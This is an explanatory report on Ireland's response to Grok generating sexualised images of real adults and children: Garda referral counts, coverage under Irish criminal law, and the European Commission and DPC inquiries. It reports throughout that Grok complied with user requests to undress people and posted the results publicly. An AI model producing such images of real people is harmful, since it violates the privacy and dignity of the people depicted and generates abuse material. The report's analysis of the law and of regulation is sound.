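Walsh told the media committee that gardaí had received "just under" 900 contacts about Coco's Law in 2025, as Sherlock reported in *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of Grok child abuse material*. Coco's Law covers ordinary photographs as well as AI-made ones, and a contact is not necessarily a formal complaint. Even so, fewer than ten AI cases is very few compared with 900 contacts, which suggests either that few victims of AI images had come forward or that gardaí did not consistently record when images were made with AI.

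### How reports became investigations and images

Most headlines about the January hearing used Walsh's word, "reports", but the articles often used other terms. The Journal put "200 reports" in its headline and "200 images" in a caption. The Irish Examiner's first sentence also described the reports as images. The Independent's *Irish police investigating hundreds of reports of Grok child abuse material* opened with "hundreds of investigations", much as Sherlock's agency story did. Two days after the hearing, The Irish Times wrote that the Garda had confirmed 200 investigations.

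| Account | Headline | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The Journal, 14 January | Reports | Reports, and images in a caption |
| Irish Examiner, 14 January | Reports | Images, then reports |
| Sherlock, 14 January | Reports | Investigations, then reports |
| The Independent, January | Reports | Investigations |
| The Irish Times, 3 March | Investigations | Investigations, referrals and cases |
| RTÉ, 3 March | Investigations | Investigations |
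| Holmes, 3 March | No count | Referrals |

By March the altered wording had reached parliament, where Murphy told Willis that another committee had heard of "200 active investigations into child sexual abuse images". Walsh had told that committee of 200 reports, some of them only indicative of abuse material. Murphy may have taken the phrase from the press. The published accounts do not show Willis correcting it.

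The journalists had some basis for turning "two hundred reports that are being investigated" into "200 investigations", but one investigation can cover several reports. Suppose a teenager uses Grok to make 30 sexual pictures of three classmates and posts them on X. A parent reports the account to gardaí, a stranger reports it to the hotline, and X reports it to NCMEC. The Garda could then have three reports about 30 images of three victims, but it would probably run one investigation rather than three, because one suspect made all the images.

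A single report could also lead to several investigations and many suspects but only one victim, if it contains pictures that dozens of users asked Grok to make from the same photograph of one child. Another report may concern an anonymous account that gardaí never trace, leaving them with an image but no suspect.

The number of images is not a reliable count of victims either. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that some creators generate large sets of pictures of the same child, so its totals do not represent separate children. The numbers of referrals and identified victims can also differ widely. Gardaí identified 151 children worldwide in 2025, one for every 169 referrals that year, although some of them may have come to light through seized devices rather than referrals.

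None of these figures counts proven crimes either, since only a court can find that someone committed an offence.

Walsh also said in January that the cyber crime bureau had cut its excess caseload from "hundreds" to around 50 or 60 cases that it had not yet started, Sherlock reported. This backlog is easy to confuse with the 200 Grok reports. It is much smaller, but that does not mean gardaí had already acted on most of the reports, because a report about a post on X might never need the bureau's forensic examiners.

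### How quickly the figure rose

The total rose from 200 to 244 in 48 days, an increase of 22%. That averages between six and seven a week.

The first 200 reports probably arrived much faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the start of the surge to 29 December, and if gardaí received all 200 after that, they came in at about 12 a day. Some may well be older, since people had been using Grok to undress women since at least May 2025. But even if the reports had been spread evenly from 1 December to the hearing, they would have averaged between four and five a day, about five times the later rate.

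A drop of that size fits other evidence that X had tightened its filters by the middle of January, but it doesn't prove that X had. Irish newspapers and politicians were talking about Grok constantly in the first half of January, so people were probably looking for such images and reporting them more than usual. RTÉ reported that the head of Hotline.ie had urged victims of AI-made material to come forward. Reports could have fallen once the attention faded, even if the number of images had not.

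Delays also complicate the comparison. A company's report takes time to reach Ireland through NCMEC, so some of the 44 could concern images from the first week of January. In that case, the number of new images was falling even faster than the number of referrals.

The two officers may also have counted differently. Walsh gave the number of reports that gardaí were investigating on a particular morning, whereas Willis, according to Holmes, gave the number of referrals they had received. If gardaí had already closed some Grok reports by 14 January, Walsh's figure would have left them out and Willis's may have included them, so fewer than 44 of the referrals would be new. If both officers were counting open cases, and gardaí had closed some between the two hearings, more than 44 would be new. The 22% is calculated correctly, but it is only a rough guide to how many referrals arrived.

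Walsh had also said that gardaí were acting on images they had come across themselves as well as on referrals. If the 200 included some of these images and the 244 did not, the two totals would count slightly different things. The effect is probably small, since Sherlock reported that gardaí do some proactive work to find CSAM online but mainly deal with referrals.

### Grok's share of all referrals

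Referrals of suspected child abuse material to the Garda rose 92%, from about 13,300 in 2024 to about 25,500 in 2025. The Irish Times described these as referrals that gardaí had to consider for suspicious activity in Ireland, so they are unconfirmed, like the Grok reports.

In 2025, the Garda received about 70 referrals a day. The 244 Grok referrals equal about three and a half days' worth, or just under 1% of that year's total. This compares only their size, because most of the Grok referrals may have arrived in 2026.

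The Grok cases may have been a larger part of officers' work in January than the yearly comparison suggests. If the first 200 all arrived in the 16 days before the hearing, they would have equalled about 18% of the referrals the Garda normally receives in that time. The later 44 would be a little over 1% of the normal number for 48 days.

The new American reporting law probably explains part of the 92% rise, since a company that starts reporting images it previously ignored will raise the total even if nobody makes more of them. The rise therefore doesn't show that offending nearly doubled. The Irish Examiner describes referrals as "increasing exponentially", but two yearly figures cannot show whether growth is exponential.

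The Irish Internet Hotline's analysts confirmed 7,877 reports of child abuse material in 2025. If about 122 of the Grok referrals met the legal definition, they would equal about 1.5% of that total. The hotline's *IIH submission to the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the national body for reports from both the public and industry, so some of the Grok reports may have reached the Garda through it.

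The hotline forwards the reports it confirms to the Garda, so adding the two totals could count the same reports twice. If all 7,877 confirmed reports were among the Garda's 25,500 referrals, they would make up 31% of them, which is hard to reconcile with Walsh's statement that the "vast majority" came from NCMEC. The Garda may record many of the hotline's reports separately, perhaps because the material is on servers abroad and there is no Irish suspect.

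Britain's IWF was already finding more AI-made abuse images before the Grok surge. It confirmed 51 reports containing such images in 2023 and 245 in 2024, an increase of 380%, according to its *Professionals working with children given 'vital guidance'*. *Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog* (Milmo, 2026) reported on 5 October that the number of AI-made abuse images identified that year had already passed the total for 2025. About three quarters of the year had gone by then, so if the same pace continued, the 2026 total would be at least 30% above that of 2025.

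That increase covers AI tools in general, so it can't be attributed to Grok. It also counts images that someone has found and identified, so better detection could account for part of it.

### Why reports cannot measure how many images Grok made

The Garda's 244 referrals happen to be close in number to the IWF's 245 reports from 2024. Those reports contained more than 7,500 images and a few videos, or about 31 images per report. At that average, the Garda's referrals would also contain roughly 7,500 images.

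The IWF's average may not apply to Grok, however. IWF analysts often deal with web pages that hold collections of images, whereas a report about Grok might concern a single reply on X. If each referral concerned one picture, the total would be 244 images, or fewer if several people reported the same picture. The number of referrals is not enough to choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of about 30 even without counting images that nobody reported.

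Before an image becomes a Garda referral, someone other than the user who requested it has to see it, or a company's software has to detect it. That person or company then has to suspect that it shows a child and report it. The report also has to reach Ireland, which usually requires some sign of a connection with the country. Pictures that users made in Grok's app or on its website and kept to themselves could easily go undetected.

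One can write the relationship as a simple formula:

images made ≈ referrals × different images per referral ÷ share of images reported

The last term is the proportion of all relevant images that end up in a referral. If every referral contained one different image and half of all such images were reported, 244 referrals would imply a total of 488 images. With 31 different images per referral and 1% reported, the total would be about 756,000. These are illustrations, not estimates, and the second is far too high to be plausible for Ireland. Nobody has published the number of different images per referral or the proportion reported for the Garda's cases, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a total from the referrals.

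Surveys of Grok's public posts, such as the one behind the Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, avoid this problem by sampling the images themselves. But dividing the Garda's 244 referrals by that number would not give the share of images that people reported, because the estimate covers the whole world, not just Ireland, and the Center used a broader test than the one in Irish law.

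## January to March 2026: whether Irish law already covered the images

Willis told the AI committee that about half of the Grok cases concerned "child pornography as it is defined". The 1998 Act sets that definition, and a picture that meets it can bring up to 14 years in prison. If a picture falls just outside it, gardaí may have only weaker laws to use, or none. In early 2026 Irish law covered sexually explicit pictures of children, including computer-generated ones, even if nobody had shared them. It also covered sharing intimate images of adults, probably including AI-generated ones. It had no clear offence of making such an image of an adult, and Grok's bikini pictures did not clearly meet the definitions for children or adults.

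Besides the 1998 Act and Coco's Law, prosecutors could use the harassment and stalking offences in the Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997. Serious cases go to trial "on indictment", normally before a jury. A District Court judge sitting alone hears less serious, "summary" cases.

| Offence | Conduct | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 Act, section 5 | Knowingly producing or distributing child pornography | 14 years |
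| 1998 Act, section 6 | Knowingly possessing or accessing it | 5 years |
| Coco's Law, section 2 | Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image, meaning to cause harm or reckless about it | 7 years |
| Coco's Law, section 3 | Recording or sharing an intimate image without consent, with distress or similar harm as a result | 12 months (summary only) |
| Coco's Law, section 4 | Threatening or grossly offensive communications, meaning to cause harm | 2 years |
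| 1997 Act, section 10 | Harassment or stalking | 10 years |

A summary conviction for any of these offences carries at most 12 months in prison (six under section 4 of Coco's Law) and a fine of up to €5,000.

### Sexual images of children under the 1998 Act

The Law Reform Commission's consolidated text of the *Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998*, which includes amendments up to May 2020, defines a child as anyone under 18. A picture counts as child pornography if it shows a person who "is or is depicted as being a child" taking part in or witnessing "real or simulated sexually explicit activity". It also counts if it shows a child's "genital or anal region" and does so "for a sexual purpose". The definition also covers any picture or information that "indicates or implies that the child is available" for sexual exploitation.

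The Act has covered computer-made pictures since 1998. Its definition includes anything "produced by or from computer-graphics", and a "person" can be a computer-generated or computer-modified "figure resembling a person". A figure with some adult features still counts as a child if that is "the predominant impression conveyed". If the person in the picture looks like a child to the court, the court treats them as one unless the defence proves otherwise.

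Section 5 covers people who knowingly produce, distribute, publish or show the material, or who hold it to pass it on. It extends to anyone who "encourages, knowingly causes or facilitates" those acts, which could matter for the companies that supply Grok. Section 6 covers possession and knowingly accessing the material online, so a prosecutor in a Grok case doesn't need a saved file. Attempts carry the same maximum sentences as completed offences.

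Police and others who handle the material to prevent, investigate or prosecute these crimes are exempt. Researchers are not exempt, but they have a defence if they can prove that they held the images for genuine research.

### Intimate images under Coco's Law

Coco's Law protects people of any age. The Irish Statute Book's *Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020* gives the text as the Oireachtas passed it. An "intimate image" is "any visual representation", "made by any means", that shows one of the following:

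- what "is, or purports to be the person's genitals, buttocks or anal region" or, for a female, her breasts
- the underwear covering those parts of the body
- the person nude
- the person engaged in sexual activity

Unlike the 1998 Act, this definition does not mention computer graphics. The argument for applying it to AI images relies on the phrase "made by any means" and the word "purports". In a written answer published three years before the Grok affair, the government said that the Act containing this definition covers images "purporting to be of another person", or deepfakes (Oireachtas, 2023).

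That reading is probably right, but the wording is less clear than the answer suggests, because "purports" appears only in the part about naked body parts. If Grok adds bare breasts to a photograph of a woman, the picture shows what purports to be her breasts, and the definition plainly applies. If Grok adds underwear, the picture shows underwear she never wore. A court could still call this a digital representation of underwear covering her body, and given the purpose of the Act it probably would, but the defence could dispute it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Three Years of Coco's Law*, had already questioned whether the Act prohibited deepfake intimate images at all.

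For the more serious offence, in section 2, the prosecution must prove that the accused shared the image, or threatened to, without consent, and that they intended to cause harm or were reckless about causing it. Harm includes alarm, distress and serious interference with someone's peace and privacy. Section 3 does not mention intention, but the prosecution must prove that the victim suffered one of these effects.

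Section 3 cases must start within two years of the offence because they are always tried summarily. For a picture posted on 1 January 2026, the deadline is the start of 2028, which leaves little time if gardaí need account records from abroad. If the accused is under 17, as a classmate might well be, the case can proceed only with the DPP's consent.

The Act defines both "distribute" and "publish" as reaching the public or a part of it. A reply from Grok in an open thread on X clearly reaches the public. A picture sent to one friend may not, and a school group chat falls between these two cases.

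### Harassment and stalking

The Oireachtas rewrote the harassment offence in 2023. Under the version in the Law Reform Commission's *Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997*, a person commits harassment by "persistently" causing someone alarm, distress or harm, or seriously interfering with their peace and privacy. The person must do this intentionally or recklessly, and a reasonable person must have been able to foresee that effect.

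Stalking, an offence under the same section, need not be persistent, but the victim must fear violence or suffer alarm or distress serious enough to disrupt their daily life.

Neither offence depends on what the picture shows, so both can apply to images that are outside the other two Acts. The culprit also doesn't have to contact the victim, because the listed conduct includes "communicating with or about a person". In *DPP v Doherty*, the Supreme Court had interpreted the older wording broadly. The Law Society of Ireland's *Indirect approaches to associates constitutes harassment under Supreme Court ruling* described that judgment as a remedy for people who find false material about themselves online.

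### A sexually explicit altered image of a real child

The 1998 Act applies if a user gives Grok a photograph of a 14-year-old and gets back a sexually explicit version. The prosecutor must prove that the picture meets the definition and that the accused knowingly produced, possessed or shared it. The Act covers simulated activity and modified figures, so it is no defence that the events in the picture never happened.

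A picture that shows nudity but no sexual activity meets this part of the definition only if it shows the genital or anal region for a sexual purpose. The request to Grok would often be good evidence of that purpose. A picture of a girl naked only from the waist up does not meet this part of the definition, so a prosecutor might have to rely on Coco's Law instead. That law covers images of breasts but, on the usual reading, requires sharing or a threat to share.

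A defence lawyer could also argue that xAI's computers produced the picture and that the user only typed a sentence. The Act does not define "produces". This argument looks weak because a photographer also relies on a machine, and because section 5 separately covers a person who knowingly causes production. A request that Grok refused could still count as an attempt.

The law gives prosecutors most of what they need here, and proving who was using the account is usually harder. The Irish Times' *Media regulator wants increased powers to investigate online platforms over child abuse* (2026) reported that Willis told the children's committee on 29 January that gardaí had "absolutely sufficient legislative power" over child abuse material, and Willis had good grounds for saying so.

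### A real child shown in swimwear

An ordinary beach photograph of a child in a swimsuit is not child pornography under the 1998 Act, and using Grok to add the swimsuit does not by itself make an image child pornography. To get a conviction, the prosecutor would have to point to something else in the image.

A sexual pose might count as "simulated sexually explicit activity", which the Act leaves undefined. Transparent or very scanty swimwear might show the genital region. A caption offering the child for sex could bring the picture under the part of the definition about availability for exploitation. This depends on the individual image, so the law could treat two bikini pictures of the same child differently.

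Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, made the Act sound wider than it is. In the Department of Enterprise's *Statement regarding AI-generated explicit images* (2026), she described it as covering material "focused for sexual purpose on genital areas". The Act requires a picture to show the body part rather than just focus on it, and a court may decide that a body part covered by clothes is not shown.

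Coco's Law does not clearly cover images of people in bikinis. Its definition lists underwear but not swimwear, although a bikini may cover no more than underwear does, and courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is unclear. An image would meet the definition if it showed a thong that left the buttocks bare, and might meet it if the garment looked more like underwear than a swimsuit.

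Otherwise, a prosecutor could try the offence of grossly offensive communication, but would have to prove that the accused meant to cause harm. Someone who posted the picture as a joke, or for other people's sexual interest, may not have meant any harm. A harassment charge is possible if the person did it repeatedly.

This is the weakest of the laws' coverage of real children, and it probably explains much of Willis's "about half".

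### An altered image of an adult that nobody shares

If a man uses Grok's app to make a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself, possessing it is not a crime, because the 1998 Act covers only images of children and Coco's Law has no possession offence. He has also not distributed, published or threatened to publish it. If he threatens her that he will post it, section 2 of Coco's Law applies even if he never does, provided he meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it.

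The only word in Coco's Law that might cover making the picture is "records", in section 3. A prosecutor could argue that generating and saving an image records it, but the Act does not define the word, and it fits secret filming much better. Even if a court accepted the argument, the offence would still require the colleague to have suffered distress or a similar effect, which would normally mean she had found out about the picture.

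If a woman discovered the images, the man who made them could also be charged with harassment or stalking, because the 1997 Act covers distress that begins when the victim "becomes aware" of the acts. If she found dozens on his laptop, a prosecutor could cite the number as evidence of persistence. It would still be hard to prove that he was reckless about distressing her if he had taken care to hide them.

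The gap is narrower on X itself because the Grok account posted its pictures in public threads, so making and publishing them were almost the same act. The AI Advisory Council, a group of independent experts who advise the government, raised the case of images that are "immediately and automatically shared" and warned about users who might not understand what they were doing, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*.

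A prosecutor would then have to show that the user, and not only the company running the Grok account, had published the picture. A user who had seen Grok answer other people in the same thread could hardly claim to be surprised that it posted the picture there. But the Act was not written with chatbots in mind, so the point is open to argument.

Even when an image is public, Willis's requirement for a "complainant" remains. Nothing in sections 2 and 3 requires a formal complaint before gardaí can investigate. The requirement is probably practical, because the victim is usually the only person who can say that she did not consent and that the picture distressed her. She cannot give that evidence if she never learns that the picture exists, and if she does learn of it, she may not want to go to court. Coco's Law makes it an offence to identify the alleged victim once someone has been charged,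 which may make that choice a little easier.

### An image of a wholly invented child

The 1998 Act covers a sexually explicit picture of a child who never existed if the figure resembles a person and the predominant impression is of a child. As with a picture of a real child, the prosecutor must prove that the accused knowingly produced, possessed or distributed it, and the maximum sentences are the same.

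With no record of the figure's age, the court has to judge it from the picture. This is easy if the figure looks eight but hard if it could be 17 or 20. The defence might point out that the user asked for an image of an adult, but that would not settle the matter if the result looked like a child. For a heavily stylised cartoon, the court would also have to decide whether the figure resembles a person at all.

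Irish courts have applied the Act to fantasy before. Mark Mulligan appealed against his conviction for producing child pornography in a Skype text conversation, arguing that it was a "fantasy conversation" with no conventional visual representation of a child. He lost, according to Irish Legal News' *Online conversation held to constitute child pornography*. His case concerned text, so it does not settle every question about AI images, but it makes it harder to argue that the Act covers only material involving real children.

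Whether the child in an image is real matters when the user is abroad. Under a 2017 law, Irish courts can try Irish citizens and residents who produce child pornography in another country, but only for an act "against a child". That rule may not cover someone who makes a picture of an invented child on a trip to Spain.

### What ministers and gardaí said about gaps

In January, ministers seemed to contradict one another about whether the images were illegal. Much of the confusion came from treating the images as one category, when their legality depended on whether they showed children or adults and whether someone had shared them.

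At the start of the month, Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), had distinguished between sharing images and generating them. In The Journal's *'Disgusting': Tánaiste urges anyone impacted by AI-generated sexual abuse to report it*, he said that it was a crime to share intimate images without consent and to generate child sexual abuse material. His account of the law was accurate, and it did not list generating intimate images of adults as a crime.

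On 13 January the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, told the Dáil, the lower house, that he had asked the Attorney General for legal advice. He said there might be gaps in the law that the government would have to address quickly. Others thought the problem was enforcement. In RTÉ's *Taoiseach to meet Attorney General over Grok concerns*, Holly Cairns, leader of the Social Democrats, said the 1998 Act already made the images of children illegal. TJ McIntyre, chair of the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, said gardaí already had the powers to investigate and should use them.

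The Garda took a similar view the next day, when Walsh told the media committee that the legislation was sufficient for the digital crimes gardaí were meeting. Asked whether AI-made sexual images were definitely criminal, he replied "my understanding is yes", and added that he had not seen an example that wasn't, the Irish Examiner reported. This is too broad if it covers every AI-made sexual image, but Walsh was probably thinking of the cases gardaí had received. He also confirmed that Coco's Law applied to AI images. A press release about this from Fianna Fáil, a party in the governing coalition, was titled *AI-generated sexual images are illegal under Coco's law* (2026), but its text referred only to sharing images or threatening to share them.

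Smyth met the Attorney General on 15 January and said afterwards that she was "confident that we have robust and effective legislation in place". Her description of Coco's Law in the Department of Enterprise statement mentioned sharing with intent to cause harm, but left out recklessness and the section 3 offence, which needs no proof of intent. She did not claim that the law covered making an image.

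Patrick O'Donovan, the media minister, was asked on RTÉ radio a day later whether sharing such an image might be a crime while generating it was not. He said "It could be", according to The Irish Times. He also suggested that there might be a loophole for a "completely AI-generated person", and promised to close any loophole that existed.

His doubt about generating images of real adults was well founded. His doubt about invented people was only partly right, because the 1998 Act covers invented children. Coco's Law protects "another person", so it probably doesn't cover invented adults, but nobody's consent or privacy is at stake in those images either. It is hard to see why such a picture should be illegal when similar pictures of consenting adults are not. A picture that combines a real woman's face with an invented body is different because it is still an image of her.

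Smyth met X's officials on the same day. She said they accepted that content on the network since 24 December had broken Irish law. This concession concerned material that X had made public, so it didn't help settle whether generating such images privately was a crime.

The Attorney General, Rossa Fanning, briefed Martin, Harris and other ministers on 19 January. Ministers asked Fanning and the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, to consider further legislation. The Journal's *Government ministers meet to discuss strengthening the laws around AI-generated sexual imagery* reported that Coco's Law might need strengthening. The ministers also accepted the AI Advisory Council's recommendations, including one to seek an EU ban on AI practices that generate these images.

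The Irish Examiner's *Grok scandal* cites an unnamed person familiar with the meeting, who said that no Irish law banned generating explicit images without consent and that only sharing them was an offence. The source added that the government would need to look at this "down the road".

The council's recommendations included a campaign to tell the public that using AI to generate such images was a potential crime, according to The Irish Times' *State's EU presidency to include work on disabling non-consensual images* (2026). For images of adults, this is hard to reconcile with the source's account unless the council meant tools that post their results automatically, as Grok did on X, though the word "potential" allows either reading.

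On 20 January Martin said there was no gap in the law after all, because the 2020 Act covered the sharing, dissemination and distribution of intimate images of adults (The Journal, *Taoiseach will contact X and ask it to turn up*). This did not answer O'Donovan, who had asked about generating such images.

Harris told the Dáil later that week that Coco's Law applied whether or not AI had made an image, and that proposals would go to Cabinet within weeks. He said there had been about 99 cases under the law, 23 of them prosecuted on indictment in the Circuit Court, according to The Journal's *Tánaiste says Cabinet proposals ready in weeks*. Those figures don't separate AI images from ordinary photographs, so they are little help in judging how well the law works against deepfakes.

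The Garda gave the clearest official account of the gap in the law at the children's committee on 29 January. Willis said that producing, circulating or generating child abuse material was illegal, with or without AI, but that for images of adults, gardaí needed a complainant and the image had to have been circulated. Ruairí Ó Murchú, a Sinn Féin TD, asked whether this meant that sharing was a crime and providing the service was not. Sherlock reported that Willis indicated it did. Ó Murchú concluded that the Oireachtas still needed to legislate.

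Ó Murchú was treating two separate gaps as one, though they need different remedies. A law against making an intimate image of an adult would apply to the person who requests it, while a law against offering a nudification tool would apply to a company even if gardaí never found a victim. Willis had also told the committee that companies and their officers could be liable under the existing Acts, so her answer to Ó Murchú did not imply that suppliers were immune.

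By February the debate had shifted from whether the law was adequate to how to change it. A bill introduced on 4 February proposed adding computer-generated images to the definition in Coco's Law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ireland* (2026). Jeremy Godfrey, the head of Coimisiún na Meán, told the AI committee that the content was already illegal but that the Oireachtas should consider stronger laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026).

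Willis agreed at the hearing on 3 March that generating images of adults was harder to investigate than generating images of children. James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael TD, asked whether gardaí were discussing stronger laws with the minister, including changes to Coco's Law. According to The Journal, she replied, "Yes, and I'm aware that's already under consideration".

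## January to December 2026: the regulators' inquiries into X and Grok

While gardaí looked for the people who had asked Grok for illegal pictures, regulators investigated the companies that built and ran it, and could act even if nobody traced a user. The European Commission, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), two British regulators and Canada's privacy commissioner all opened inquiries between 12 January and 17 February 2026. In June the Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the law. In early December the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, were still investigating, and the DPC does not appear to have announced a decision.

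### Why regulators and police work separately

To bring a user to court, gardaí need evidence that a particular picture meets a legal definition and that a particular person knowingly made or shared it. The prosecution must then prove both beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator instead examines how a company designed, tested and ran its service. Much of the evidence is in the company's own files, such as risk assessments and complaint records, and the usual penalty is a fine or an order to change the service.

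The same picture can have different legal consequences for the user and the company. A teenager who gets around good, well-tested filters to make a sexually explicit image of a classmate may have committed a serious offence while the company has met its duties. A company that launches an image editor without considering how people might abuse it may have broken regulatory law, even if most of the pictures are bikini images that no criminal statute clearly covers. Regulators therefore did not have to wait for gardaí to work through the 244 referrals.

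A fine, however, does little for the person in the picture, because the money goes to a public budget and the user who made the request stays anonymous unless police identify them. The division between regulators pursuing the company and police pursuing users is not absolute, since prosecutors in Paris are criminally investigating X itself.

### Who regulates X in Ireland

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties.

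Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's national authority for the DSA. It supervises other duties of platforms based there, such as how they handle user complaints. It also enforces the Online Safety Code, a set of Irish rules for video-sharing platforms.

The DPC enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Because X runs its European business from Dublin, the DPC leads on complaints about the company from across the EU, so people in other member states whose photographs Grok altered depend largely on the Irish regulator.

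On 8 January, while the images were still spreading, Coimisiún na Meán said the European Commission was responsible for overseeing how X assessed and reduced its risks, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM ‘engaging with EU’ on Grok concerns* (2026). The Irish regulator could not open its own case on whether X should have tested Grok more carefully before adding it to the network, but it could talk to the European Commission and gardaí, tell the public where to report images, and help users who had trouble reporting illegal content to a platform.

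An Irish woman who found a nudified picture of herself that week could report the post to X, and contact Coimisiún na Meán if X's reporting system failed her. Neither step would have made X switch off the tool that produced the picture. Coimisiún na Meán later called for stronger laws.

The Online Safety Code did not fill this gap, because it deals mainly with video and Grok's public account mostly posted still pictures. Smyth, the junior minister for AI, cited the code to X as one of Ireland's legal protections. The regulator opened its first investigation under the code on 8 September, into X but not Grok. *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2026) lists two concerns: whether X's age checks keep children away from pornographic and extremely violent videos, and whether its parental controls work and are easy to find. The maximum fine is €20 million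 or 10% of the company's relevant annual turnover, whichever is greater.

X has also fought Coimisiún na Meán in court over a separate investigation, under way since December 2025. In July X argued in the High Court that the regulator had acted unlawfully by referring information to its supervisory team, according to The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026). On 8 October X lost a challenge to how the regulator handles user complaints, probably in the same proceedings. It had claimed that Coimisiún na Meán was exceeding its powers, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). The ruling did not concern Grok's pictures, but a defeat would have hurt the regulator because complaints are one of the few parts of the problem it can police by itself.

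### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its investigation of Grok on 26 January. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says that the risks "seem to have materialised" and that people in the EU have suffered serious harm. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* noted that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome. Coimisiún na Meán could not have started such a case itself, but it is formally associated with the investigation.

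The main duties are in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, as Bellissens explained in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026). Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess the "systemic" risks of its service, meaning those that could affect the public widely, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. For Grok, the Commission named the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

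Before a platform introduces a feature that will have a critical impact on its risks, it must also assess that feature separately and send the Commission a report. This is probably the easiest duty to check, because the Commission would have received any such report. X could still argue that the duty did not apply, either because Grok's new functions were not a big enough change or because Grok was another company's product.

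Suzanne Vergnolle examines that second argument in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle looked at the legal and technical links between X and the three versions of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have included it in the reports.

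This argument is convincing for the Grok account on X, because users called it up inside X, it worked on photographs posted on X, and it published the results there. If a platform could leave such a tool out of its risk report, it could leave out almost anything by having a sister company build it. The argument is harder to make for Grok's separate app and website, which people could use without opening X.

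The reports' approach to protecting children also made this kind of abuse easy to miss. Vergnolle found that they focused mostly on checking ages and controlling which children could use the network. A child whose photograph a stranger alters may not have an account. One report acknowledged that people who spread CSAM work hard to evade controls, but still classed its spread on X as a "low risk item".

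On the duty to reduce risks, Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, that is very few for a product with tens of millions of users. But the team worked on Grok, so X might argue that the Commission can't judge X's own safeguards by the team's size, which again raises the question of how separate Grok is from X.

The Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, before the surge, according to Commission text published by IT-Online. Some were about antisemitic posts that Grok had made earlier that year. X therefore knew more than three months before the end of December that the regulator considered Grok relevant to its duties under the DSA. This makes it harder to argue that X left Grok out because of an innocent reading of the law.

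### What the Commission can do, and how long it takes

The Commission can demand information, conduct interviews and carry out inspections. According to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026), it can also impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". X had announced its block on undressing real people twelve days before the case opened, which probably weakened the argument for interim measures, but the block would not excuse a failure to assess the risk beforehand.

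If the Commission thinks X broke the rules, it will first publish preliminary findings. X can then read the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. After that, it can issue a final decision of non-compliance, with a fine of up to 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out these steps. The size of any fine on X may depend heavily on whether the Commission counts only the Dublin company's turnover or the wider group's.

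If X fixes the problems, the Commission could also end the case by accepting binding commitments from the company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), which published Bellissens's note.

On 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still treated the result as open. Other DSA cases have taken longer. The Commission opened its first case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years later. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in January 2028. The Meta findings, also published on 3 December 2026, took even longer, as the Commission had opened those proceedings in April 2024. Meta has yet to answer the findings on scam advertisements.

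The €120 million fine was for deceptive design, a lack of openness about advertising and poor data access for researchers, not for Grok's pictures. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed measures to correct those breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. The investigation of Grok continued separately.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge, said when the case opened that it would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service". Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the law as well as of X, because the American government has been pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly. On this view, if the Commission cannot get results over sexual images of children, where the illegality is least in doubt, it will struggle to enforce the law on disinformation or addictive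 design. The case may be less clear than this suggests, because many of the pictures were probably outside the criminal definitions and the Commission has to judge X's procedures rather than the pictures.

### The Data Protection Commission's inquiry

The DPC told X on 16 February that it was opening an inquiry and announced it the next day. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the inquiry covers the apparent creation and publication on X of intimate or sexualised images of people in the EU and neighbouring EEA countries, including children, without their consent. It will examine whether X Internet Unlimited Company complied with four articles of the GDPR:

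- Article 5 sets the basic principles. A company must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for a clear purpose, and must not use more than it needs.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override.
- Article 25 requires a company to build privacy protections into a product's design and default settings.
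- Article 35 requires a company to assess the effect on people's privacy before it starts to use data in a way that is likely to put their rights at high risk.

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and altering it is a use of that data. People whose pictures strangers gave to Grok had not consented, so X would probably have to claim a legitimate interest. The DPC would be very unlikely to accept that a user's wish to see someone undressed outweighs that person's rights.

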